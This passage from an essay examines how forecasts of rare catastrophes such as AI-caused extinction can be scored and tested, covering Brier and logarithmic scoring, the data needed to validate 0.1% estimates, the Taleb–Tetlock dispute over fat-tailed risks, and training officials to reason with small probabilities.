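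The Brier score can even favour someone who dismisses a risk completely over someone who overestimates it. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of zero adds 0.01 to the average penalty and a forecast of 25% adds 0.0225, so the forecast of zero scores better. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, note that a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.1%, a forecast of zero would score better on average than a forecast of 0.3%.

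### Logarithmic scoring

The logarithmic score, which depends on the ratio between probabilities, treats small ones more strictly. The penalty is

−ln(probability given to what actually happened).

The table shows how much a wrong forecast adds to the average penalty under each rule.

| True chance | Forecast | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.007 |
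| 0.1% | 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.0098 | 0.37 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster equally for mistaking a 10% risk for a 0.1% risk and for the reverse. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error nearly four times as much as the second, which fits the usual view that missing a real catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

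Neither scoring rule works for human extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty. Forecasts can be scored only if extinction has not happened, and in that case the lowest forecast gets the best score. A forecaster who cares only about their score should therefore say zero, whatever they believe. Scoring could still work for a catastrophe with survivors, if they checked the forecasts.

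### Three thousand cases without a disaster

A better scoring rule also can't make up for a lack of data. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a claimed probability if the observed results would have had less than a 5% chance under it. The table shows how many cases in a row must pass without the event to meet that standard.

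| Claimed probability | Event-free cases needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

A few dozen cases are enough to show that a forecaster's "10%" is too high for things that almost never happen. The same test for a forecast of "0.1%" takes about 3,000 cases, or 30 years at 100 independent questions a year. Related questions count for less, since 29 forecasts that all depend on whether the same AI company releases the same model are closer to one case than to 29.

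Even thousands of cases may not show which of two low forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 cases would be enough to choose between a forecast of 0.1% and one a third as large. If 0.1% was correct, the results would be inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the logarithmic score. They used 0.1% elsewhere in the paper because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. Seismologists can collect cases from many places and years, but there are no cases of extinction from AI.

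Karger and colleagues propose scoring people on their forecasts of early warning signs that might precede a catastrophe and are common enough to test. This could show who understands how a catastrophe might develop, but someone still has to judge how often the warning signs lead to one.

Another approach is to wait until the outcomes of long-range forecasts are known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2023) examined forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise evidently helps with some slow-moving questions and not others, so we can't use these results to decide whether to trust the AI experts' median of 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

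AI systems can now make far more forecasts than people can. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, according to *The Copier Line*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. Whichever side is right, even a system that makes a million forecasts needs thousands of independent events to show that the outcomes it rates at 0.1% happen about 0.1% of the time.

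### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for such risks. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call it a "masquerade" to use tournaments to assess harms with "fat tails", in which a few extreme events do most of the damage. Their main example is pandemics. Past averages are a poor guide to such harms because one new event can exceed all the earlier ones combined.

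Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the mathematical objection. A tournament can ask for the probability that deaths will exceed some threshold, but a government also needs to know how far above it they might go:

expected deaths from events above the threshold = threshold × probability + expected deaths beyond the threshold.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people. The first term is 1% of a million, or 10,000 expected deaths. On a Pareto curve, a standard model of fat tails, the total is the first term multiplied by α ÷ (α − 1), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The total is 20,000 expected deaths if α is 2, and 110,000 if α is 1.1. A forecaster could get the 1% right in both cases without noticing that expected deaths were more than five times higher in one than in the other. If α is 1 or less, as Taleb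 and colleagues believe it is for pandemics and wars, the formula gives no finite answer, although the world's population sets an upper limit on deaths.

This objection is weaker for extinction than for other disasters. Extinction kills everyone, so the expected number of deaths among people alive today is its probability multiplied by about eight billion. The objection applies fully to a "catastrophe" that kills at least a tenth of humanity, since the death toll could be anywhere from about 800 million to nearly ten times that.

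Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks, because the intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon. They conceded that the benefits of their methods probably "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", but added that nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb can't do without probabilities. A government that takes precautions against every possible disaster would let anyone with a frightening enough story veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator, so it has to judge how likely each story is. Better forecasters would reduce the number of false alarms. In Tetlock and colleagues' illustration, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats would also respond to 50% of false ones if it relied on superforecasters,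 and to 67% if it relied on ordinary forecasters. Policymakers would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

Taleb has the stronger argument about evidence. A superforecaster's record on questions between 10% and 90% gives little reason to trust their estimate of a 0.1% risk, and Tetlock and colleagues hardly dispute this. But Taleb's position doesn't help a government that can't afford every precaution decide which ones to take. Tetlock and colleagues are right that any such choice relies on some judgement of probability, even if nobody writes it down.

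The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities would change decisions. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% has ever made a practical difference. Each example suits the side that chose it. For instance, a precaution that breaks even at 5% becomes worthwhile when the chance rises from 1% to 10%, but it is worthwhile at both 15% and 17%. The gap between 0.1% and 10% is even wider than the gap in the pandemic example, so it should matter to a policymaker who understands and believes the figures.

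### Training the people who read forecasts

Taleb and colleagues write that, in their experience, decision-makers are usually not well equipped to handle probabilities. If so, training forecasters solves only part of the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 10% won't help an official who treats it like 0.1%.

Some training improves how people reason with probabilities. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that briefly teaching 43 analysts how to lay out and combine the information in a problem made their probabilities more consistent with one another. Officials also struggle with consistency. Friedman asked some of them to judge a statement and others to judge its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average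 answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If asking about an AI catastrophe added even one percentage point to people's estimates, 0.1% would become 1.1%, while 10% would only rise to 11%.

Visual aids and impact calculators have made people's valuations more sensitive to size, but they help with the decision at hand and don't teach a lasting skill. Friedman's trial did teach something, but it measured how accurate officials' estimates were, not what they would do about a risk. An official could become better calibrated and still support the same policies for a 0.1% risk as for a 10% risk.

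A randomised trial in Pakistan comes closer to measuring a change in policy. The economists Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen trained civil servants in causal inference, the study of how to tell whether a policy caused a result. The trained officials were more likely than others to choose a deworming programme after seeing evidence for it from randomised trials. But the training taught them which studies to trust, not how much more a large probability should count than a small one.

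Governments have also set up their own forecasting programmes. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade from 2010, and the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials, in 2020. ScienceBlog reports that several of the military colleges that worked with Friedman have since made forecasting training part of their core curricula. These programmes show that governments are interested in better forecasts, but participation in them is not evidence that ministers decided anything differently. To test for that, an evaluator would have to record what officials planned to do, show the forecast to only some of them, and compare their later decisions.

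Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a programme might have more influence if officials knew its record, and ask whether a president would be more likely to act on a warning after seeing how accurate the briefers had been. That might work for a warning of a 10% chance of war next year. But no briefer could have the record needed to support a p(doom) of 0.1%, and a good record on ordinary questions might lead an official to trust that figure more than it deserves.

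Karger and colleagues proposed that forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, and this may also be the most relevant training for officials who have to use such figures. A computer can run thousands of simulations with a known chance of disaster, providing cases that the real world lacks. Officials could set a budget for prevention, watch about one world in a thousand end badly, and then repeat the exercise with one in ten. This might teach them how different the two risks are, though not how dangerous AI is. Researchers could then test whether trained officials would pay much more to reduce a 10% risk from AI than a 0.1% risk, and compare them with untrained officials. If the training had only made officials less sure of every number, the gap between the two payments might shrink.
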